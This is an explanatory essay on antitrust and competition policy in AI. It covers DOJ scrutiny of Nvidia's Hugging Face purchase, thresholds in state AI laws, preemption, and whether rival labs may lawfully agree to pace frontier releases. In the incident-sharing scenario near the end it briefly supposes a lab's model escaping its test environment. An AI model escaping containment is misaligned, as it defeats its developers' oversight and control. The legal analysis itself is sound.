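The Justice Department took responsibility for Nvidia in June 2024, when it and the FTC divided the AI industry between them and the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. The department soon asked about Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software lets customers get more work out of their AI chips. Such software could reduce chip sales, so Nvidia might have had a reason to buy it and neglect it. Nvidia completed the purchase in December 2024 and later published part of the software for anyone to use, which is some evidence that the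 company didn't want to suppress it.

At a Washington conference on AI in July 2025, Trump said he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia to give it some competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in the audience. Trump said his advisers had told him that a breakup would be very hard, and that rivals would need at least ten years to catch up even if Nvidia were badly run. He said he then met Huang and came to admire him. Within weeks of the speech, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell certain chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

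Trump described Nvidia as having a very large lead, which is not illegal, and he didn't mention any conduct that a court could rule against. A break-up would also be hard to design, because Nvidia sells chips, software and networking equipment that work as one system. A court could separate the networking business, most of which Nvidia acquired by buying Mellanox in 2020, but that would barely affect Nvidia's position in AI chips.

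The department's staff continued to investigate. Stan (2026) says in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the inquiry now covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies, and whether it has pressured buyers. One of the acquisitions is SchedMD, whose open-source software assigns work on supercomputers, including some used for national security. Nvidia bought SchedMD in 2025 and promised to keep the software open-source. 鲍 says in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

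That could be unlawful tying, which means using power over one product to make customers buy another. For example, a cloud company might want 50,000 chips but prefer another supplier's network switches. If Nvidia will deliver only 30,000 unless the company also takes Nvidia's switches, the company may give in, and the other supplier loses the sale even if its switches are better. Antitrust law treats this more severely than an ordinary discount if the seller has real power over the first product, as Nvidia probably does. The evidence of coercion is uncertain, because a supplier with too few chips has to ration them and may have innocent reasons for favoring customers who buy complete systems.

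This investigation began under Biden and has continued under Trump, as staff-led inquiries often do. 鲍 notes no sign of Trump's direct involvement.

### The Hugging Face purchase

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main platform where developers share open AI models, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for retaining employees, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and its users include over 18 million developers and 200,000 companies.

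This time, Nvidia is buying the whole company instead of using a license. The deal is far above the filing threshold, so the government can review it before it closes.

In late October, Reuters reported that the Justice Department was asking whether the Nvidia-Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

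The department is examining whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to put rival chipmakers at a disadvantage, a theory antitrust lawyers call foreclosure. Hugging Face is useful to chip companies because developers who download a model there also get software that runs it on chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and others. Without banning those chips, Nvidia could have new models ready for its own hardware on the first day and for AMD's a month later, or leave faults in a rival's software unrepaired. Developers would then keep buying Nvidia's chips because they gave less trouble. Nvidia could also learn early which models and competing chips were becoming popular.

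The government would have to show that Nvidia had both the ability and the incentive to do this. The incentive is easy to see from its chip prices. Nvidia makes $22,500 on a chip that sells for $30,000 at a 75% margin. Suppose favoring Nvidia's hardware drove some developers away and cost Hugging Face $100 million a year in profit. Nvidia would recover the loss by selling about 4,400 more chips a year. The industry ships the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s every quarter.

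Nvidia's ability to do harm through Hugging Face is less certain. Anyone may copy open models, and other sites could host them. AMD and Google can write software for their own chips and offer it directly. If Hugging Face became obviously biased, its users might leave, but they would do so gradually because developers and model makers each want to be where the other already is. Small delays in support for rival chips might never annoy users enough to make them leave.

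Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to let it work with other companies' chips and clouds. The promise about models is easy to believe because open models give people more reasons to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia presents Hugging Face as a counterweight to closed systems such as OpenAI's. But keeping the promise about chips would require Nvidia to help its direct competitors sell hardware for years, against its own financial interest.

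A promise in a press release also can't be enforced like a court order. Nvidia made similar promises about Arm, and the FTC sued anyway. The department could seek a consent decree requiring equal treatment of rival chips, but somebody would have to judge whether a late update was due to discrimination or a shortage of engineers.

Hugging Face's owners can defend their deal the same way Groq's owners can. The price rewards people who spent a decade giving developers free tools, and Nvidia can afford to keep the platform running. A neutral buyer might have been better for competition, but a rival chipmaker or cloud company wouldn't have been neutral either, and it isn't clear who else would have paid nearly $13 billion.

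In October, Nvidia was discussing a takeover of, or a larger investment in, Reflection AI, an open-model developer it already backs. Owning both a developer of open models and the main place to find them would give Nvidia a reason, which it mostly lacks now, to favor some models over others.

Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported that the Justice Department was reviewing the purchase alongside the broader investigation. The department declined to comment on the review but told reporters it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. A month earlier, when asked about Groq, it had said its priority was affordability.

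At the end of October, the department had not publicly issued a second request for documents or moved to block the deal. This does not mean it had approved the deal, because the first waiting period starts when the companies file, not when they announce the deal, and they can restart it by withdrawing and refiling. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, which would leave enough time for a full investigation if the department opened one soon.

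## Deregulation, open models and government stakes as competition policy

Antitrust cases are slow, and some of Trump's advisers prefer to protect competition by avoiding rules that only large firms can afford to follow. On this view, if startups can enter the market freely, dominant firms will lose market power without a lawsuit, and antitrust enforcement will matter less.

### The argument that regulation protects incumbents

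Vice President JD Vance argued at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He also promised "a level playing field" for Big Tech and Little Tech alike, according to an Associated Press story carried in Value The Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*. Competition was a small part of the speech, and antitrust enforcement is not among the four priorities listed in Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): American leadership, light regulation, AI free of ideological bias, and growth that helps workers.

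The economic argument is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year in staff, testing and lawyers, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A rule that requires companies to get permission can do more harm than one that only adds costs. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines from 1938, admitted no new major carriers in the 40 years before Congress deregulated the industry.

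David Sacks has applied the argument mainly to Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups, Pietsch (2025) reported. In March 2026 he said Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which developers would need Washington's approval to release models. But he allowed that it might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. In August 2026 he predicted "long queues" of models waiting for approval.

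Sacks made the argument most precisely in response to a legislative plan that Dario Amodei published on November 30, 2026. The plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside the labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and might let the government block training or releases. Sacks called these requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

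The point about model families is a good one. A lab can assess one model and sell it to a million customers, while a company that builds 100 custom models for 100 customers might need 100 assessments, depending on whom the law covers.

### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic says it asks for rules that exempt small companies. Co-founder Jack Clark argued in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. He said Anthropic had backed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, only because Congress had failed to act. In August 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier labs while giving smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

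The framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 largely supports his claim. According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) whose developers also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A startup that trained a large model but met neither financial threshold would be exempt.

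In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had written and shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Sacks objected to its 10²⁵ threshold and said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. He added that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

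Sacks is right that the computing threshold is low. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would then take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Many startups can raise that much, and the cost falls every year. The second condition, on revenue or research spending, therefore provides most of the protection for startups. Sacks's forecast would be right if a law dropped that condition, but wrong for nearly all startups if the law included it.

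Some critics on the left share his suspicion of the labs but not his conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design that regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who favors stronger safety rules, also attacked the leaked bill. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who defended the text as a translation of the June framework that did not include everything the company wanted. A company can propose a sound rule that also benefits it, so the text of the rule is better evidence of whether it is sound than anyone's account of the company's motive.

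### Who the state laws cover

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both combine a computing threshold with a revenue threshold.

| Rule | Computing used in training | Size of developer | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the full duties | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
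| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Independent evaluation; the government could block dangerous releases |

The companies that clearly meet both state thresholds are all established companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Anthropic's revenue is about 130 times the revenue threshold. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the full duties by putting its lab in a small subsidiary.

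A startup could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and still fall below the revenue threshold. At the prices assumed above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, which the best-funded new labs can afford before they sell much. Lawfare describes both laws as shielding smaller labs through the revenue test, and reports that startups dispute Amodei's view of how well such rules protect them. The startups are partly right in California, where a developer that crosses only the computing threshold must still publish a report on each new frontier model, disclose serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, though these duties are much lighter than an audit or a licence.

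Most custom models fall below the state thresholds. Sacks has cited the coding company Cursor, which built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training by multiplying a model's active parameters by the units of text it learned from, and then by six. With about 32 billion active parameters and 30 trillion units, Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, well under both Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶. If a company then used three times as much computing on further training, and the law counted the original run too, the total would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is above Anthropic's threshold but less than a quarter of California's. Sacks's objection is strongest here, because Anthropic's proposal might cover a successful software company that nobody thinks of as a frontier lab, once it earned $500 million from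 AI.

Thresholds also go out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that any such threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. California requires a state department to recommend changes every year, though only the legislature can make them. A law that exempts small developers may also miss some of the danger. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize with few guardrails.

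### What compliance costs

There are no good data yet on what the state laws cost, because one is less than a year old and the other hasn't taken effect, but the likely range can be estimated. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, compliance would take 1% of revenue if it cost $5 million a year and 10% if it cost $50 million. Losing 10% would hurt a company that was losing money. But $50 million seems too high for laws that mostly require a developer to write down and publish its safety practices. It may not be too high for a law with outside audits, which Illinois will require of large developers every year from 2028.

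The best evidence for the fixed-cost argument comes from privacy law. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15%. The market for those vendors became about 17% more concentrated, as websites dropped small vendors and kept Google. But the European rules applied to companies of almost any size, so the study is better evidence on rules without thresholds than on SB 53.

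A threshold can do harm if companies stay small to avoid it. In France, where extra labor rules begin at 50 employees, economists have found unusually many firms with 49. An AI company is less likely to stop growing at $499 million in revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and a company growing that fast would not give up its next year of sales to save a few million dollars.

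The larger risk to startups is indirect, because a law that exempts them may still cover the company whose open model they use. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so if a law held large developers responsible for later misuse, Meta or Nvidia might stop releasing open models. Startups would then lose a cheap input. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but neither the state laws nor his broad outline settles how a developer of such a model would meet an approval requirement.

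The most concentrated layers of the AI stack became concentrated with hardly any AI regulation, which is a wider problem for the argument that deregulation promotes competition. Deregulation removes only the barriers that government creates, and Nvidia's software and Google's default contracts kept rivals out without any safety law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame the concentration on the government's failure to regulate the older markets that AI depends on, such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing.

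### Open models and computing power

Officials in both administrations have supported open-weight models as a form of competition policy, because these models give startups a cheap input and limit what labs can charge. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models can set the price for everyone else without winning market share. In October 2026, three days after introducing a closed frontier model, Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable open-weight model from an American company.

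Data from Vercel, a software company that routes developers' requests to many models, support part of that argument. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56% of the text passing through its service but received only 14% of estimated spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Customers therefore paid about eight times as much per unit of text for closed models. Developers evidently switch to open models when those are good enough. But many still pay more for closed ones, so open models limit what labs can charge for routine work more than for the hardest tasks. Vercel's customers are also mostly software developers, who can switch more easily than a hospital or bank.

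So far, the federal government has supported open models mainly by encouraging them and not restricting them. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 favored them, but no statute protects them. The dispute has since turned to China, whose companies make many of the best open models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as disagreeing all year about China and open models. Both have a commercial interest, since open models compete with Anthropic's products and create demand for Nvidia's chips.

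The Action Plan also proposed wider access to computing power. It said that the largest cloud providers often require long contracts that many startups can't afford, and recommended a financial market where companies could buy computing in smaller amounts. Since 2024, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot program that gives researchers free computing and data. In 2025 the foundation sought an operator for a permanent version, offering up to $35 million over five years. By comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $35 million every eight hours.

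The comparison is a little unfair, because the money is for running the program and donors supply much of the computing. Those donors include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so the public alternative to the large suppliers depends partly on their donations. The program helps universities study AI but does little for a startup that wants to train a competing model.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

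Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is the deregulation policy that officials most often defend as helpful to startups. The argument is that complying with up to fifty different sets of state rules is expensive, and a large company can spread the cost over more sales. This argument fits some laws much better than others. Colorado's 2024 law on AI in hiring, lending and housing covered businesses that used AI as well as those that built it, and gave only partial relief to businesses that used AI and had fewer than 50 employees. Overriding a law like that could save a small company a significant amount of money, but overriding the RAISE Act would save it nothing because the act doesn't apply to small companies.

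Large labs want preemption too. OpenAI's proposal for governing frontier AI described preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk or the thresholds for deciding whom to regulate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic prefers a narrower version. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to act on matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

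Congress has not passed any version of a moratorium on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An order can't repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

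The closest thing to a compromise was a June 2026 draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In return, the largest labs would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. By early December, Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

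Preemption will probably become even harder. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws will survive, though possibly alongside a federal standard.

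Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a different form of relief, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* objects that the act would create a way to undo federal rules of all kinds. The act could also fail as competition policy. A startup would benefit from a waiver, but large firms already employ people to write applications and argue for them in Washington.

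### Contracts, stakes and data centers

The administration has become a customer, shareholder and business partner of some of the largest companies in the market while promising to stay out of it. Its reasons have been speed, national security and a return for taxpayers, and rarely competition.

In August and September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each agreed to sell AI assistants to federal agencies for $1 or less. The stated purpose was to get government employees using AI quickly and cheaply. A startup can't match a price of nearly zero, and it may have to spend a million dollars or more on security approval before it can sell to an agency. Once employees have built their work around one assistant, the supplier can raise the price. The deals probably weren't illegal predatory pricing, which requires a price below cost and a realistic chance of recovering the losses later. With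 four rivals offering nearly the same terms, none could count on recovering its losses. The deals are better evidence that the leading labs compete with each other than that other companies can enter the market.

In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Congress had already approved. It wanted to keep advanced chipmaking in the United States and give taxpayers a share of any profit. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The objection is that it now gains when Intel does well, while also setting tariffs, export licences and subsidies for Intel's competitors. A chip designer that needs an export licence might think it wise to give Intel some business without being asked. But TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and Intel is one of the few companies that might become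 an alternative. If the money helps Intel become one, chip designers will have more choice. Sacks later opposed government stakes in AI companies, but he was responding to a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders, not to the Intel deal.

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in exchange for permission to sell them. In December, Trump approved sales to China of a more powerful Nvidia chip in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the administration later collected the 25% as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China. Officials said the sales would keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology and earn money for the Treasury.

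At 25%, the government receives $2.5 billion for every $10 billion of chips Nvidia sells under the arrangement, so it has a financial interest in the sales of a company that the Justice Department is investigating. There is no evidence that this has influenced the investigation. The terms also depend on the president's discretion, which gives suppliers with access to him an advantage over those without it. When chips are scarce, sales to China also leave fewer for American startups to buy.

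**Large data centers.** The day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to invest up to $500 billion in data centers over four years. He promised to help them get electricity. In July 2025, aiming to build faster than China, he ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers and to offer federal land. The order counts a project as a data center only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power. Epoch AI estimates that data centers cost $38 billion a gigawatt to build, so one of that size would cost about $3.8 billion, far more than most startups could afford.

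A startup can still rent space in someone else's data center, and more capacity should eventually lower the price. Stargate's American partners, Oracle and OpenAI, also have small shares of the cloud market, so their data centers could take business from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But OpenAI needs much of the capacity for its own models, and a rival lab would be seeking to rent the rest from its largest competitor.

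## Whether rival AI labs may lawfully agree to slow down

Most of the policies described so far aim to make AI companies compete harder, but in September 2026 the heads of several frontier labs said the labs were already racing too hard. Dario Amodei proposed that rival labs coordinate on pacing, or deliberately slowing the development or release of more capable models, and acknowledged that some of the necessary conversations might need a waiver from antitrust law. No court has ruled on such an agreement. The closest precedents concern engineers, dentists and carmakers. Under these precedents, labs can cooperate extensively on safety, but an agreement on when to release a model, or how capable it may be, would be legally risky.

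### What a plaintiff has to prove

A private plaintiff suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act has to prove that the defendants made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained trade, and that it caused the plaintiff an injury of the kind antitrust law covers.

Parallel behavior does not prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that the regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons not to expand. If four labs all delayed their next models after the same alarming incident, each could argue that it also had its own reasons.

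An agreement doesn't have to be written down, or even discussed in private. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all of them as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without proof that they had discussed it with each other. A public essay asking rival labs to slow down together somewhat resembles that letter, but a plaintiff would still need evidence that the rivals acted on it.

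Making statements publicly is not a defense either. Airline passengers sued the four largest US carriers in 2015, claiming they had agreed to limit the number of seats. The passengers relied heavily on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". A judge let the case proceed in 2016, and two of the airlines later paid a combined $60 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

The requirement of antitrust injury comes from a 1977 Supreme Court case about bowling alleys. Brunswick, a large manufacturer, had taken over some failing alleys and kept them open. A local competitor sued because it would have earned more if they had closed. The Court held that antitrust law does not compensate losses caused by more competition. A person who pays $20 a month for an assistant that improves more slowly because of an unlawful agreement has a better claim, because they get less for their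 money. Someone who uses the free version would have trouble claiming damages, which the law allows only for losses to "business or property".

### Delay as a limit on output

Cartels traditionally agree to produce less so that prices rise. A pacing agreement would limit output in a less obvious way. Customers could use existing models as much as they liked, but they would get better ones later than they would have under competition. Antitrust law covers that kind of harm too. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The dentists had jointly withheld a service their customers wanted, and the Court condemned the agreement without requiring a detailed study of the market, even though they hadn't fixed prices.

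Delay could be expensive for customers. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If prices would otherwise have kept falling at that rate, an agreement that held back the whole industry by four months would make customers pay about 2.35 times as much for the same performance as they would without it. This is the worst case, because most pacing proposals would slow only the most capable models and leave labs free to make the others cheaper.

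An agreement to train more slowly could also cut the labs' computing bills without letting a rival get ahead. The labs' fears about safety may still be sincere, but a judge would see competitors who stood to gain financially from competing less, as the members of an ordinary cartel do.

If compared to a cartel, the labs could reasonably answer that they would still set their own prices and compete on speed, reliability and everything else below the limit. Judges are also reluctant to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar types of agreement. A judge might therefore examine the effects of a pacing agreement instead of condemning it outright, but the labs couldn't count on that before signing.

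### Safety as a defense

The hardest precedent for the labs to overcome is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to cut corners, producing unsafe bridges and buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true. It held that the law does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and that an industry that wants an exception for safety should ask Congress.

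Labs would be making the same kind of argument if they said they must slow down together because competition pushes each of them to release dangerous models. In 2021, the NCAA, which runs college sports, asked the Court for lenient treatment because of its educational purpose, and the Court again said to take that argument to Congress.

Antitrust law leaves some room for good motives. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered an agreement among MIT and the Ivy League universities not to outbid each other with financial aid for the best students. The court ordered a full examination of the agreement, partly because spreading aid more widely might give poorer students more choice of university. The universities could present this social purpose as a benefit to their students.

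Labs could try something similar. If customers can't tell which models are safe to connect to their bank accounts, a common standard might improve the products and win the trust of people who now avoid them, and courts accept better quality as a justification. The argument is weaker for the dangers that worry the labs most. If someone uses a model to attack a power grid, most of the victims will be people who never bought it. Protecting them may be a good reason for a law, but it is hard to present as a benefit to competition in the market for AI models.

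### The carmakers and smog

The nearest American precedent for an agreement to delay a technology is a case that never went to trial. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the controls without royalties, but the department said they had also agreed on when to install the equipment, so that no company would gain an advantage by going first. It alleged, for instance, that in most of the country they had held back a device for capturing engine fumes until the 1963 model year, although they could have installed it a year earlier.

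The companies settled that autumn without admitting the charges. A consent decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls. For a time, it also restricted their joint statements to regulators and their exchanges of technical information.

The carmakers' case ended in a settlement, which doesn't bind later courts. The facts also differ, since the carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that protected the public, whereas the labs want to delay products they consider dangerous. But that difference may not help the labs much under *Professional Engineers*, because in both cases competitors would be deciding together when customers could have an improvement.

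Farmers in the smog litigation sued the carmakers over crops that smog had damaged. In 1973 the federal appeals court for the western states held that they could not recover antitrust damages because they were too far removed from the market where competition had suffered.

A later dispute over car emissions shows how much antitrust scrutiny can depend on who is in office. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted a California plan to cut emissions by more than the first Trump administration wanted to require. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had illegally agreed with one another, but closed the investigation in February 2020 without bringing a case. A company faces less legal risk when it makes a commitment to a government rather than to its competitors, but an unsympathetic administration may still investigate it.

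### One pause in four forms

Suppose four labs have each trained a model that is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks, and each could release it on March 1.

**One lab waits on its own.** If the first lab decides by itself to hold its model back until June, Section 1 doesn't apply, because the lab has agreed with nobody. The other three may notice the delay and decide to wait too. Announcing "we will wait until June" is safe, but "we will wait until June if the others do" may be an offer to coordinate. In 2006 the FTC used section 5 of the FTC Act against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors on a public call how the company would end a price war if its rival cooperated. Valassis had to agree to an order even though the rival never accepted.

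**The labs share incident reports.** One lab's model gets out of its test environment, and the lab tells the others how. Courts judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and this one would very probably pass. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a report on an AI incident is much the same. The danger is that the report might also include commercial information. If the lab mentions that its next model won't be ready until September, the other labs learn that they don't need to hurry. An outside body could collect the reports and remove release dates, prices and computing plans before passing them on.

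**The labs adopt a common safety test.** Industries often write joint safety standards, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. But companies have sometimes misused the standards process against competitors. In the 1970s, employees of a company that made safety devices for boilers used their positions on an engineering society's committee to obtain a letter casting doubt on a competitor's device. The competitor sued, and the Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982. In 1988 the Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the standard.

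The labs' test would be fairly safe legally if independent experts helped write it, smaller labs could take it at a reasonable price, and each lab decided for itself what to do about a bad result. A test that costs $20 million to run would be harder to defend, because it could keep startups out. If the labs also promised not to release any model that failed, that would come close to an agreement to delay.

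**The labs agree on a delay or a cap.** All four promise to release nothing before June, or nothing that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability. A plaintiff would call this a limit on output and ask the court to condemn it without further inquiry. If the judge applied the rule of reason instead, the plaintiff could point to the labs' large combined market share and the improvements customers had to wait for. The labs would then need a justification that *Professional Engineers* does not rule out. Even if they found one, the plaintiff could reply that a common test, with each lab deciding for itself how to act on the results, would do nearly as much good with less harm to competition.

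A short, specific delay would be easier to defend than a general promise to go slower. If the labs needed three weeks to repair a flaw they all shared, and the delay ended when they had repaired it, they could argue that the delay was a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. They could not argue this for a cap with no end date, because it would not be part of such a project.

### Official routes to legal comfort

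Labs that want to cooperate can ask the government how it would react, or they can use one of several procedures that reduce the legal risk. None of these options is well suited to an agreement to delay.

The Justice Department will review a proposed arrangement and publish a "business review letter" saying whether it intends to sue. The procedure suits a safety test or a system for sharing incident reports, but a letter usually takes months and covers only conduct that hasn't started. The department's intentions can also change. It gave the engineering body IEEE a favorable letter about its patent rules in 2015, then revised its view in 2020. Stanley Woodward now controls the Antitrust Division, which writes these letters. The administration has already called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

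The FTC offers advisory opinions on proposed conduct, from either the commission or its staff. If the commission changes its mind, it won't take action over what a company did in good faith while relying on a commission opinion. A staff opinion gives less protection. Neither kind of opinion binds the Justice Department, and neither agency can stop a state or a customer from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection against private suits. Companies that form a joint research venture and notify both agencies within 90 days face actual rather than triple damages, and the court must apply the rule of reason. If 20 million subscribers each lost $5, triple damages would be $300 million, and a court could make any one of the labs pay all of it. Under the act, the total would be $100 million.

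The act could cover a joint laboratory that develops safety tests. It generally doesn't cover an agreement that restricts what the members may research on their own, so it would be of little use for a pause. In 2004 Congress extended the act to organizations that write technical standards but excluded the companies that take part in them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to what the labs would need. It lets the president sponsor "voluntary agreements" among competitors, and it gives participants a defense against government and private antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment during the pandemic. The president must first find a direct threat to national defense or preparedness, and the attorney general must find that an arrangement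 less harmful to competition wouldn't work. Officials also supervise the meetings. A government worried enough about AI could probably meet these conditions. But the labs can't start the process themselves, and Trump has rejected their calls for regulation.

Labs may also lobby together for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since a 1961 case about a railroad campaign against truckers. The four labs could therefore agree to urge Congress to limit the training of new models. They could not agree to observe that limit while Congress considered it, because the protection covers the request to Congress and not a private agreement to do the same thing.

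### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers filed the first suit over pacing on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in Northern California. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

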